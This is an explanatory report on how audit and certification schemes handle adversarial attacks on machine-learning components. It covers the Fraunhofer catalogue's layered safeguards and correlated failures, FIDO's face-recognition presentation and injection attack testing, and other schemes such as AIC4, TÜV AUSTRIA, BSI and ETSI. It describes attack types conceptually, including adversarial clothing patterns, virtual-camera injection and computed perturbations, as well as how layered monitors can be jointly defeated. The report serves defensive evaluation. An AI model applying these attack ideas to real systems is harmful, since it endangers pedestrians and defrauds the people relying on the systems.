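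For robustness, Poretschkin and colleagues require the developer to choose a metric and a target range for each disturbance inside the boundary, and to explain why the target suits the application. The developer must also describe how the model was trained to be more robust, for example with adversarial training, and show that the test data represent the disturbances.

The test data must differ enough from the training data to show whether the component has learned only one pattern. For example, a component trained on images rotated by 90 degrees may still fail at 45 degrees. The developer tests the component alone, then again as part of the working application under real conditions. In operation, software should check the inputs and outputs where possible. If the component estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 km/h, for instance, a redundant unit should verify the result.

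The catalogue relies heavily on testing with prepared data sets, which work well for noise and blur but less well for attacked images, because an image that fools one version of a model may not fool the next. If the developer computes the attacked images once and reuses them after retraining, the component may appear robust only because the attack is out of date. A footnote cites guidance on evaluating adversarial robustness, but the catalogue's robustness criteria do not specifically require an adaptive attack. An assessor can still insist on one, because the developer has to show that the method used to create the test data is suitable.

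For each type of input beyond the boundary that the component should intercept, the developer specifies a response, such as handing control to the user. The developer also specifies how reliable and fast the detection must be. If the list of possible inputs is incomplete, the catalogue also requires the developer to remove part of the data, retrain the component on the rest, and check whether the detector recognises the removed part as unfamiliar. This tests whether the detector can handle inputs its designers didn't expect, but doesn't test it against deliberate deception.

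### Evidence about the surrounding application

Functional safety covers what happens when the component fails anyway. In the catalogue's example of a photo that deceives a face-recognition model, checking for blinking is a measure within the AI application itself, while adding an infrared camera belongs to safety and security. Other measures compare an output with earlier frames or with readings from separate distance and speed sensors.

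When the application detects an error, it can either keep basic functions running for a short time, which is a fault-tolerant response, or switch to a fail-safe state. If a car's detector can no longer reliably locate an object, the car can use the last known position, provided the object was far enough away for the car's speed. Otherwise it should brake or otherwise enter a fail-safe state. Where the application is meant to be fault-tolerant, Poretschkin and colleagues require that a single error of the component does not compromise safety. Applications with a high protection requirement also need a stop function that overrides everything else and stays active until someone deliberately resets it.

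Developers have to test these responses by triggering the detectors on purpose. Before the application goes into operation, a comprehensive real-world test must cover all the safety functions and how they work together. The required test data include accident scenarios, critical situations and inputs outside the boundary, but the catalogue does not name adversarial inputs separately, and it defines functional safety in terms of accidental harm. The car has to brake whatever caused the error, but the definition could affect which tests the developer runs, and a monitor tested only on broken cameras and bad weather could pass.

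The risk area for integrity and availability deals with attackers directly. Poretschkin and colleagues assign adversarial attacks to reliability because of their cause, but say that ordinary IT security measures should also help reduce the risk. This differs slightly from the 2019 rule, under which security applied only once the component's defences had fallen short. The two dimensions now work in parallel.

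The measures include encrypting the model's parameters, restricting the number of queries, and keeping logs for investigating incidents. If someone steals the parameters, the operator can retrain the model or return to an earlier version. These measures make attacks harder, especially on an online service, where an attacker may need hundreds of queries. They are less useful against stickers on a road sign. Adversarial inputs often transfer between models, so an attacker can compute the stickers without contacting the car, and retraining the car's model may not help much. If such an attack makes the component fail, the application depends mainly on functional safety.

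Both dimensions also require the developer to plan for change. The operator has to follow research on new attacks and review the safeguards at set intervals. For reliability, the catalogue's example is a yearly check of whether a detector recognises new road users, such as e-scooter riders. A yearly check may be enough for changes in traffic, but it is probably too infrequent for attacks, because AI agents can now attempt to break a defence for a few dollars.

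### An invented example with three layers

Suppose an assessor is examining a car's pedestrian detector, and testers run it on 1,000 scenes in which people wear clothing with an adversarial pattern. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The attack fools the component in 300 scenes, or 30%.
2. A monitor inside the component, which looks for suspicious images, misses half of those, leaving 150.
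3. A lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, misses a tenth of the people in the remaining scenes, leaving 15.

The residual failure rate is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.015, or 1.5%. If the developer had left out adversarial training and the attack fooled the component every time, the failure rate with the same two safeguards would be 5%. The component's own robustness therefore still matters in a system with good safeguards.

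Different parts of the catalogue cover the three figures:

| Figure | What it measures | Where the assessor examines it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Attacks that fool the component | Reliability: robustness |
| 50% | Successful attacks that the monitor misses | Reliability: intercepting errors at model level |
| 10% | Successful attacks that the lidar misses | Safety and security: functional safety |
| 1.5% | Attacks that get past all three | Functional safety, then the final assessment of the whole application |

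The 1.5% is correct only if the lidar is no more likely to miss a person when the monitor has also failed. Suppose that, across the 300 scenes in which the attack fools the component, the monitor misses 150 people and the lidar misses 30. If all 30 are among the 150, 30 people go undetected and the residual is 3%. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results as before, even though the combination misses twice as many people.

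Both results assume that the attacker was trying to fool only the component. An attacker who knows about all three layers can search for a change that defeats them together, and the rates of 50% and 10% then no longer apply. If every attack that fools the component also fools the monitor and the lidar, the residual is 30%. It could be higher if the attacker finds a better attack on the component.

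How close an attacker can get to 30% depends on what the layers share. The component and the monitor use the same camera image, so a single printed pattern could fool both. The lidar measures shape and distance, so the attacker would probably have to change more than the print on a jacket to fool it. An assessor should therefore give more credit to a safeguard that relies on a different physical signal than to a second model that uses the same camera.

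Repeated attempts also increase an attacker's chance of success. If an attack has a 1.5% chance of success and the attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%. This is unlikely to be a problem with pedestrians, but it would be with an online service. Poretschkin and colleagues tell developers to assume that automated attacks will be frequent, which is a good reason to limit queries.

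### Who has to check independence

The catalogue covers dependence between safeguards in two places. Where several measures complement each other in intercepting errors at model level, the developer has to show that the risk of correlated failure is manageable. The developer also has to document that tests of the functional-safety safeguards correlate only weakly with tests of the model-level detectors. The assessor has to judge the evidence in both cases.

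Poretschkin and colleagues do not say how weak a correlation has to be. In the example, if ρ is the correlation between the monitor's misses and the lidar's misses, the probability that both miss is

0.5 × 0.1 + ρ · √(0.5 · 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.9) = 0.05 + 0.15ρ.

A correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, raises the residual from 1.5% to 1.95%, an increase of almost a third. At a correlation of one third, the highest these rates allow, the residual reaches 3%. An assessor should therefore look at the joint failure rate rather than accept a description such as "weakly correlated".

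Testers can easily measure the joint rate by running the same 1,000 attacked scenes through all three layers and counting how many get past every one. If the failures are independent, the expected number is 15, typically give or take about 4, so a result of 28 would be strong evidence that the safeguards fail together. The testers should then repeat the exercise with an adaptive attack on the complete application, because an attacker can make previously independent failures dependent.

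This work fits best in the comprehensive real-world test, since all the layers are present by then. The functional safety assessor should be responsible for checking it, with help from the person who attacked the component. If no one has that task, the 1.5% could be wrong even if three specialists each confirm a correct figure.

The monitor's location also affects the paperwork. If the monitor sat outside the component and compared successive frames, both safeguards would come under functional safety. The catalogue's passage on weak correlation covers only the relationship between functional safety measures and model-level detectors, so it would not expressly apply, but the assessor would have just as much reason to check how strongly the two safeguards are correlated.

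### The final assessment across dimensions

At the end of each dimension, the assessor classes the remaining risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The reliability summary has to consider whether safety and security measures reduce the effect of component errors, and the safety and security summary has to consider the contribution of reliability. A final assessment then covers all the dimensions together:

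- If any relevant dimension has an unacceptable risk, the assessor must not call the application trustworthy.
- If all the risks are negligible, the application counts as trustworthy.
- If some risks are acceptable but not negligible, the application can count as trustworthy only if conflicts between dimensions make those risks unavoidable.

The catalogue's condition about conflicts would cover a bank that has to explain its credit decisions to customers even though the explanations help attackers, because transparency then conflicts with security. But the best-known drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that conflict is entirely within reliability. If the condition is taken literally, a developer could not use this drawback to justify a non-negligible risk from attacks. Assessors could feel pressure to call such a risk negligible instead, so a certificate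 should state the estimated failure rate as well as the category.

The category also depends on how often attacks occur. A residual of 1.5% per attack may be negligible if almost nobody attacks the application, but unacceptable if anyone can buy the jacket and a successful attack causes injury. The catalogue requires an estimate of the likelihood of attacks, but past incidents predict future attacks poorly because attackers respond to opportunities.

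### Where responsibility can get lost

In principle, the rule gives every attack a place in the audit, but the reliability and security assessments can each rely too much on the other. The white paper does not specify how much the component must achieve before responsibility passes to security. The catalogue leaves this to the application boundary, but the developer must consider the safety measures when setting that boundary, and the safety analysis builds on the reliability analysis. A developer could therefore justify a weak component by pointing to the monitor, and light testing of the monitor by pointing to the component's robustness tests.

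Poretschkin and colleagues also allow developers to refer to documents from another risk area instead of repeating them. This saves work, but an assessor has to follow the references to check that they lead to actual evidence. A simple safeguard would be to require the reliability team to hand over a number, such as the 30% in the example, and the security team to start its analysis from that number.

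The damage ratings can also leave a gap. If the worst result of a failure is medium financial damage, the catalogue rates the protection requirement as medium for reliability but low for safety and security. The assessor can then skip most of the safety and security chapter, including the risk area on attackers, but must still consider functional safety if the model-level detectors depend on it. This is probably sensible for a route planner, but it means that the second half of the rule does not apply to every application.

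A more serious limit is that the catalogue does not address how several AI components in one application interact, although it can be used to examine each one separately. If the lidar in the example has its own neural network, an assessor could obtain the 30% and the 10% from separate audits without testing the two networks together. The catalogue does make an exception for ensembles, in which several models contribute to one output, and treats them as a single model. An assessor could sometimes use this exception to treat both networks as one component and attack them jointly.

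The catalogue also leaves out risks that it does not classify as specific to AI, such as poor code quality and insecure hardware, because other standards already cover them. But an attacker could combine both kinds of risk by disabling the lidar by conventional means and fooling the camera with a printed pattern. Each part of that attack would belong to a different assessment, and both products could pass their own tests. The catalogue requires developers to list the functional safety standards they have also used, so the assessor at least knows where to look for the conventional part.

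### The lack of fixed thresholds

Poretschkin and colleagues set no minimum robust accuracy because, they argue, a threshold that suits one application would be too low or too high for another. Instead, the developer proposes a target based on the possible damage, and the assessor judges whether it is appropriate. This follows established practice in IT security, where the same requirement to resist manipulation can lead to very different technical measures.

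The disadvantage is that two assessors could accept different results for similar products. One might pass a pedestrian detector that attacks fool 30% of the time, while another might allow at most 10%. This conflicts with an aim of the 2019 white paper, which was to let customers compare applications from different suppliers. A product that misses a target also doesn't automatically fail, since the developer can record the shortfall and argue later that the remaining risk is acceptable.

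A strong reply to this criticism is that a robust accuracy of 70% means little unless we know the attack, the perturbation budget and the rest of the system, so a universal pass mark could reward developers for choosing an easy test. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, reach a similar conclusion from work on a driverless regional train. They use thresholds as verifiable requirements, but warn that definitive thresholds for a single component can create false confidence in the safety of the whole system. They want experts in safety, AI and the application to discuss the evidence together and document why it is sufficient.

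The case-by-case approach works only if assessors have the expertise to challenge the developer's targets, and more specific guidance would make this easier. The catalogue cites a German standardisation roadmap that recommends minimum scores for machine translation on a common quality scale, 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. Similar minimum values could work for adversarial attacks within a narrow class of products, such as pedestrian detectors in cars, provided that they come with a required attack method. Cremers and colleagues already expected special catalogues for particular application areas and risk classes. Until those exist, two certificates based on the general catalogue are comparable only if they state the threat model, the attack and the joint failure rate.

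## Face recognition: testing deliberate deception against a pass mark

Face recognition is one of the few fields where certification schemes set a fixed pass mark for resisting deliberate deception. A laboratory tries to fool the product a set number of times with photographs, screens and masks, and the product fails if too many attempts succeed.

### A photograph in front of the camera

A phone with face recognition might unlock when someone holds up a printed photograph of its owner. The Fraunhofer catalogue's version of this example has two safeguards, a blink check in the component and an extra sensor outside it, but each stops only some attacks.

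FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry group that promotes passwordless sign-in, describes cheap software that can make the face in a single photograph blink, smile or speak. Most phone screens may not work for showing a face to a near-infrared camera, but a printed photograph could, depending on the printer. A lidar should detect that a photograph is flat, but it may miss a mask because a mask has depth.

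### Presentation, injection and computed changes

A face-recognition model turns an image x into a list of numbers, f(x), and compares it with the list v computed from a stored photograph of the right person. It accepts the face if the distance ‖f(x) − v‖ is below a threshold.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something false, such as a photograph of the owner, to a real camera. A good photograph gives a small distance because the face in it is the owner's. The model has recognised the face correctly, but the product has not detected that no living person is present. Adversarial training of the recogniser would not help, and a more accurate recogniser might accept the photograph more often. Products therefore add presentation attack detection, often called liveness detection.

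In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video into the data stream, for instance with software that imitates a camera. Extra sensors help less here, because the attacker may be able to replace their data too.

Another method is to compute a change from the model. In *Invisible Mask*, a 2018 study of attacks with infrared light, which camera sensors record but people cannot see, the attacker keeps their own face and searches for a change δ that makes ‖f(x + δ) − v‖ small. Here the recogniser itself is wrong, as it was with the stop sign. An attacker who can inject a video can also combine the methods, because they can alter every pixel value in it.

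### The error rates in ISO/IEC 30107-3

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test presentation attack detection and report the results. Schemes such as FIDO's add the pass marks. Three of the error rates are easy to confuse:

- **APCER**, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine.
- **BPCER**, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine users that the detector takes for attackers.
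- **IAPAR**, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of attacks that the whole system accepts as the right person.

Suppose a laboratory shows a product 150 paper masks. The detector classifies 30 as real faces, so the APCER is 20%. Only 9 of those 30 look enough like the victim to match, so the IAPAR is 9 in 150, or 6%. An attacker who makes better likenesses could raise the IAPAR towards 20% without getting better at evading the detector.

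A test with poor likenesses would therefore make the product look more secure than it is. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) describes work on face-swapping apps in the laboratory of biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers. One app's output matched the target in every frame. Another's looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the person's movements, and none of its frames matched. FIDO requires laboratories to check the quality of each photograph or mask before using it, for example by showing that another system with no attack detection accepts it.

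### How FIDO tests a product

FIDO runs one programme for biometric components, such as the fingerprint or face sensor in a phone, and another for remote face verification, in which software compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Both sort attacks by the effort they take:

| Level | Effort | Examples for faces | Required in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no expertise, ordinary equipment | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone, deepfake made from one photograph | Six types |
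| B | Up to a week, some proficiency | Video on a screen, paper mask, deepfake made from several images | Eight types |
| C | Over a week, experts, special equipment | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, more sophisticated deepfake | No |

The laboratory then works through the following steps:

1. Enrol 15 people.
2. Choose the 14 types of attack, including four at Level B that suit the product's technology. Two printer models can count as two types.
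3. Make one photograph, video or mask of each type for each person, 210 in all.
4. Present each one 10 times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total.
5. Count every acceptance as an error. If the product fails to capture a face at all, the attempt counts but is not an error.

| Programme | Most acceptances for any one type | Most acceptances over all types |
|---|---|---|
| Component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | No separate limit |
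| Component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | No separate limit |
| Remote face verification | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

A product that accepted 10 attacks of every type would meet the limit for each type, but its 140 acceptances would far exceed the overall limit.

These figures come from version 4.1 of the requirements, which the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* listed as active in August 2026. Biometric Update reported in October that version 5.0 requires more test subjects at Level 2 and lower rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Its article mentions no change to the limits for attacks.

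The false accept rate measures how often a product accepts a stranger who isn't trying to look like anyone else. At Level 2 of face verification, version 4.1 limits this rate to 1 in 3,000 comparisons, but it allows each type of attack to succeed up to 7% of the time, which is 210 times as often. As the FIDO Alliance itself points out, a buyer can't judge a product's resistance to attack from the false accept rate alone.

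### What zero successes in 150 attempts shows

Suppose a product rejects all 150 attempts with one type of paper mask. It passes, but its true acceptance rate for that mask could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 150 are rejected is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which equals 5% when p = 1.98%. With a true rate of 2%, about one test in 21 would end with every attempt rejected, so the result cannot rule out 2% with much confidence. A true rate of 5% is very unlikely, because fewer than one test in 2,000 would then end that way.

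The usual shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 2% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. FIDO allows up to five verification transactions in remote face verification, so if the transactions were independent, an attacker with a 2% chance each time would have almost a 10% chance overall. At the permitted 7%, the overall chance would be about 30%.

The attempts are probably not independent, though, because the laboratory made 15 masks and showed each one 10 times. If a mask tends either to work every time or never to work, the test has given 15 pieces of evidence instead of 150, and the upper limit rises to about 18%. The correct limit probably lies between 2% and 18%, and a test report could narrow that range by giving the results for each mask. Using more masks and showing each one fewer times would provide more evidence from the same 150 attempts.

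A pass near the limit is even weaker evidence. With 10 acceptances in 150 attempts, the observed rate is 6.7%, but the 95% upper limit is about 11% even if the attempts are independent. A product that really accepted 10% of one type of attack would pass that part of the test about one time in nine.

FIDO accounts for sampling error in false acceptances of strangers by applying its limit to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval. For attacks, it applies the limit to the observed rate. If it treated attacks the same way, a product could accept at most 7 of 150 attempts instead of 10, assuming the attempts are independent. FIDO defends its approach by saying that vendors will aim for rates well below the limit to avoid failing by chance. That is plausible, but the certificate should then give the measured rate as well as the pass.

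The FIDO Alliance (2024) certificate for iProov's Dynamic Liveness gives an IAPAR of 0.00%. If the laboratory ran all 2,100 attempts described in version 4.1 of the requirements, the upper limit is about 0.14% for the average across all attack types, but still 2% for any single type. The certificate doesn't list the attacks. It refers to version 4.0 of the requirements and is valid until January 2028, three and a half years after it was issued.

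### Testing for injected video

FIDO does not require its laboratories to carry out injection attacks. The vendor of a face-verification product must document its protection against them, and the laboratory checks the documents. This check provides much weaker evidence than 2,100 attempts. *Seeing is Living?* (2022), which presented a tool for testing six commercial liveness services with deepfakes, warned that vendors may not actually support the features they claim.

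CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), fills part of the gap. This European technical specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. It covers both the false image or video and the method of getting it into the data stream, and a product must recognise at least one of the two.

The specification weights factors such as the time and expertise an attack needs, instead of using a fixed list of attacks. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), the "Substantial" level includes virtual webcams and emulators (programs that imitate a phone). For the "High" level, the test laboratory iBeta also tampers with the phone's camera service and installs altered versions of its operating system. An attack's weight can fall as tools improve, so an attack once used only in the High test can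 later count towards Substantial. The test can therefore keep up as known attacks get easier, but someone still has to notice new ones.

Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard* reports that the certifier used at least 15 types of false image or video and at least three injection methods in one High-level evaluation. The European standard for identity proofing by trust services requires a High-level test for its "Extended" level. ISO and IEC are preparing an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456. They circulated a first working draft in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and iBeta expects publication in 2027.

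Recent products have done well. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 1.3%, so the product would wrongly flag about 13 in every 1,000 genuine users. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reports the same BPCER for iProov in a test by another laboratory, which found no successful injection method in 40 days of work. A long search by specialists is better evidence than a count of repeated attempts, because the specialists can change their approach when one fails. But the result is harder to express as a percentage, because nobody knows how many attacks they did not think of.

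Injection again raises the question of who is responsible for what. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the European specification, leaves out presentation attack tests and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. A secure chip that signs the camera's images could be one of the best defences against injection, but a different assessor has to examine it. Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium told the October conference that vendors disagree about which parts of the data's route they are responsible for. Some consider the data outside their scope once their app has processed it, although an attacker can still inject a video after that point.

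### Attacks on deployed systems

Specialists disagree about how well products now handle presentation attacks. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Allgrove calls the detection systems fairly mature and effective, and says the industry's main fear is injection attacks. Schuckers (2025) concluded from a series of detection competitions that presentation attack detection "is still not a solved problem". Both could be right if the best commercial products are much better than the average competition entry.

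Injection attacks appear to be increasing quickly. Allgrove mentions an online community of 45,000 users that shares information about carrying them out. A 2026 market report forecasts more than 300 million injection attacks in 2028, but the report is a buyer's guide, and its forecast does not include how many attacks will succeed.

Research by Persona, an identity-verification company, and the University at Buffalo found that injection attacks more often show a real face than an AI-generated one, although generated video gets most of the attention. It also found that most of these attacks use a basic virtual camera. Persona sells protection against them, so independent data would be useful. If the finding holds, a detector that looks only for signs of AI generation would miss much of the fraud, because a stolen recording of a real person contains none.

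Other evidence can come from outside the image. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, notes that the US financial-crime agency FinCEN lists the use of a third-party webcam plug-in during live verification as a warning sign. Another defence is to set a challenge that an attacker can't predict. In a method Schuckers described, the phone's screen shows random shapes and the software looks for their reflections in the user's eyes, in the right order. With four possible shapes and a sequence of five, a video recorded in advance would have one chance in 1,024 of matching. An attacker who generates video in real time could do better, but would have to add the right reflections almost immediately.

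These accounts rarely name a product that an attacker defeated, so readers cannot tell from them whether certified products fail less often than others. FIDO's rules make this comparison harder, because the laboratory is allowed to give its report only to the vendor and FIDO, and the vendor decides whether anyone else sees it.

### Why a pass mark works here, and what it leaves out

Face verification only has to decide whether the live person in front of the camera is the person in the reference photograph, and that question has a clear right answer. The situations a pedestrian detector must handle can't be listed in a comparable way. Laboratories also know the common ways to fake a face and can make the fakes in batches. FIDO tests the product as a whole, including the sensor, signal processing, comparison and decision. An infrared camera therefore improves the result only if it stops attacks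 that the rest of the product would have accepted, and nobody has to estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying rates from separate audits.

The limits are a policy choice and have changed a lot. FIDO's early 2018 draft allowed an acceptance rate of up to 50% for some types of attack and 20% for most. The 2020 version lowered the limit to 7%, and the 2021 version brought back a less strict level with a limit of 15%. FIDO added deepfake videos to the test in 2023. A certificate therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the requirements the product was tested against.

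More attempts would narrow the uncertainty about the attacks in the test, but not about attacks outside it, such as silicone masks, which FIDO describes but does not require. New types of attack are a bigger problem, and the test procedure gives little warning of them. The laboratory has to send the vendor its recipes and materials well in advance, so a vendor could tune the detector to those particular masks and printers. A scheme could reduce this risk by keeping one or two types of attack secret until the test.

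FIDO's list of example attacks on faces also omits computed changes. A laboratory could include one among the four attack types that it tailors to the product, which would bring the test closer to an adaptive attack, but it is not required to. FIDO quotes a related standard, ISO/IEC 19989-1, under which injected data belongs in a biometric evaluation only if the attack exploits a weakness in the recognition algorithm. Ordinary IT security evaluation covers other injected data. A computed change fed in behind the camera would exploit such a weakness and so belong in the biometric evaluation, but FIDO's own test covers only attacks presented to the camera.

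FIDO's test focuses on attacks that need little expertise, but AI agents may soon let someone with moderate skill prepare a computed attack within a week, which would put it at Level B. FIDO expects to revise its levels as knowledge of attacks spreads, and it could add computed attacks to the test without changing the 7% limit.

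## How other audit schemes place adversarial attacks

The Fraunhofer rule divides adversarial attacks between reliability and security. Other schemes place them differently, as a hypothetical example can illustrate. A bank uses a cloud service to detect forged payslips in loan applications, and a fraudster finds a small change to a scanned forgery that makes the model classify it as genuine.

At least four schemes could apply to this service. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) covers cloud services that use machine learning. The inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA uses a catalogue to certify machine-learning applications. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) introduced this catalogue, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) updated it. BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*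 (2025) is for banks and insurers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, applies to AI systems in general.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Heading for adversarial attacks | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, AIC4 | A cloud service and the provider's processes | Security and robustness, separate from reliability | Risk analysis, safeguards, description of the service's robustness and its limits | The customer judges what is sufficient |
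| Schweighofer and colleagues, TÜV AUSTRIA | An application, its data and its development | Robustness, under functional requirements; also the security risk analysis | Possible attacks, possible defences, tests with current attacks | Set for each application |
| BSI, finance criteria | An AI system in a bank or insurer, including its governance | Security and robustness | Technical tests and documents | Evaluation requirements for each criterion |
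| ETSI, EN 304 223 | An AI system and the organisations that develop and run it | Cybersecurity | Threat analysis, security tests, incident and recovery plans | No numerical threshold |

### AIC4: a report for the customer

AIC4 extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. C5 requires a provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4's criterion SR-02 extends this to AI-specific attacks. According to BSI's web page on AIC4, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the provider must analyse what a lack of robustness could cause and introduce safeguards. The audit report describes what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and where its limits are.

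For the payslip service, the report might name evasion as a risk, describe the provider's adversarial training and query limits, and disclose that some altered forgeries still pass. The bank would then have to decide whether that is good enough. BSI warns that a report alone does not show that a service is robust enough for a particular use, and it leaves any remaining risk with the customer. Leaving this decision to the customer is reasonable up to a point, because a provider may not know whether its customers are sorting photographs or approving loans, but it assumes that the customer can interpret a robustness test.

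BSI also acknowledges that how far anyone can audit robustness is still an open question. BSI does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and there is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets the criteria. It recommends that customers ask for new reports regularly, for example every year. It has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria continues, so providers still use the 2021 version.

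### TÜV AUSTRIA: a test of the model and a separate security analysis

The 2021 TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue applied only to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The current version has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss adversarial examples under robustness, which is part of the functional requirements.

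The developer must assess the possible attacks, usually with a distance measure that suits the inputs, and consider which defences are feasible. The model must also be tested with state-of-the-art attacks suited to the application. If the developer has added a defence, the assessment must show how much robustness that defence adds. Schweighofer and colleagues do not explicitly require an adaptive attack, but an auditor could reasonably insist on one as part of the state of the art.

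TÜV AUSTRIA's minimum performance requirements differ by application. The developer derives them from the application's purpose, legal obligations and a risk analysis, which can include the risk of attacks. The test result must exceed the minimum by enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the minimum accuracy is 90% and the model gets 94% of the test inputs right. With 100 inputs, a model with 90% accuracy would do at least this well about 12% of the time, so the result is not sufficient. With 200 inputs, the probability falls to about 3%, below the usual 5% threshold, and the model passes. This is stricter than FIDO's treatment of attacks, which compares the observed rate directly with the limit.

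TÜV AUSTRIA's statistical test accounts for the choice of test inputs but not for the choice of attack, so a model that passes could still fall below the minimum against a better attack. Repeated testing can also produce a pass by chance. A model exactly at the minimum has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so a developer with ten independent attempts would have up to a 40% chance of passing at least once.

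The catalogue also lists evasion under secure software development, where the developer has to include AI-specific threats in the risk analysis. It covers only basic software security, and Schweighofer and colleagues want systems with relevant risks to be certified separately under standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, for information security management. The payslip service could therefore have two certificates without anyone having tested the model together with the bank's other fraud checks.

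Even so, it probably helps to list attacks in the risk analysis. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found that some developers did not consider malicious users at all. The certificate confirms only that an application meets TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue. It does not come from an accredited scheme or replace an assessment under the EU AI Act.

### The BSI criteria for finance

BSI published its finance catalogue in June 2025. According to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine, the catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules.

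Like AIC4, the finance catalogue combines security and robustness. According to iason, another consultancy, the evaluation opens with a questionnaire that is used to adapt it to the system and its risks. ADVISORI's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector* covers white-box, black-box and backdoor attacks, and recommends adversarial training, checks on input data and third-party penetration tests. None of these summaries mentions a common minimum for robust accuracy.

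According to iason, a bank can use the catalogue for a self-assessment or hire an external auditor. A self-assessment could help find weaknesses early, but developers often fail to break their own defences, so it would be poor evidence for a certificate.

Germany's banking regulator, BaFin, wants firms to simulate evasion and poisoning and to run penetration tests for AI-specific weaknesses, according to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*. The article describes this as cyber-resilience testing, so a bank's security team may have to deal with the altered payslip even if the model's developers have already tested for it.

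### ETSI EN 304 223: everything under security

ETSI, a European standards organisation, treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. Its standard contains 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old models, and assigns duties to developers, system operators and those who control the data. Developers and operators must ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

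Taken literally, this would mean any successful attack breaches the standard. But ETSI also accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after organisations apply their controls. The standard sets no number and requires no specific attack, so an assessor has to decide how many altered payslips the model may accept before it no longer "withstands" the attack. In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that a companion specification for assessing conformity was still in development.

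Under the standard, a developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the operator, who must include it in its own threat model and inform the people who use the system. The cloud provider would have to warn the bank that altered scans can get through, and the bank would have to warn its loan officers. The bank could then ask employers to confirm applicants' incomes. Like the Fraunhofer rule, this rule covers attacks that the component cannot withstand, but it passes them from one organisation to another instead of from reliability to security.

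Some of the provisions most relevant to attacks are only recommendations. Testing before release is mandatory, but ETSI only recommends using independent testers and testing a major update as if it were a new model. The standard's examples of attacks that a threat model should address are data poisoning and two kinds of privacy attack. They do not include evasion, although it fits the standard's definition of an adversarial attack.

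### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a study of what any robustness audit should include. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. They invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the requirements, and received 128 usable responses. Respondents expressed agreement in about 81% of their ratings, and 41 requirements met the researchers' standard for strong support. Two respondents' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, but nobody has rated it.

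Several requirements would help an auditor examine the payslip service. The audit must state its claim and scope, including whether it covers deliberate attacks, natural disturbances or both. It must also state what the auditor may inspect and how any restrictions limit the conclusion. For example, an auditor who can only submit scans and read the answers cannot run a white-box attack, so the report should not imply that the model would withstand one. The same principle applies to the bank under the requirement on outside suppliers, because the bank may have no access to the model it rents.

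Owotogbe and colleagues also require a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including the discovery of new attack methods. This goes further than ETSI's recommendation to retest after major updates, because a better attack can make an unchanged model less secure. A separate ETSI specification may help because, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*, it sets out a framework for assessing AI systems continuously, particularly those that change over time.

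The threat model is less prominent. Owotogbe and colleagues list it as a key concept, but none of the 44 requirements uses the term, so an auditor would have to include it under the more general duty to state the assumptions behind a claim. The requirements call for tests with adversarial examples but do not mention adaptive attacks. One reason could be that the literature search was limited to work that mentioned both an interview or survey and practitioners, developers or similar groups. It may therefore have missed much of the technical research on attacks.

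The support for the requirements is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 8% of those invited responded, and the researchers had sought people interested in robustness. Respondents could easily agree that an auditor should be independent without knowing whether a list of 44 requirements helps auditors find more weaknesses. Nobody has yet tested this in real audits. A useful trial would give auditors products with known weaknesses and compare how many they find with and without the list.

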